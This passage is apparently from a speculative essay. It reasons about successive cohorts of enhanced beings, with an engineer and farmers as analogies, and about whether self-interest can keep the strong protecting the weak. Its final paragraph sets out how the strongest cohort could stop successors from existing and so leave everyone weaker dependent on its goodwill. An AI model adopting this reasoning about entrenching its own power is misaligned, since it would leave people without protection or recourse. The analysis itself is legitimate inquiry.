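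The last cohort would have no self-interested reason to protect earlier ones, since nobody stronger would arrive to reward or punish it. If everyone knew which cohort would be last, the one before it would expect no protection and have no reason to give any, and the same would be true all the way back to the first. Self-interest can therefore support the custom only while nobody knows when enhancement will end. Very intelligent beings might be good at working that out, for instance by calculating how far computers could still improve.

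The custom might also exclude ordinary humans while it lasted. The engineer needs only a rule that protects people like her, such as "the strong must provide for everyone with an enhancement." The farmers need a rule that covers them too, and they would have the best chance of getting it from the first cohort, which would include their own children.

Instead of trusting its successors, the strongest cohort could prevent them from existing. Like the farmers before the enhanced dug the channel, it would face a rising power whose promises it couldn't believe. If it banned further enhancement, it would be the last cohort and have nobody stronger to fear. Everyone weaker would then depend on how much it cared about them.
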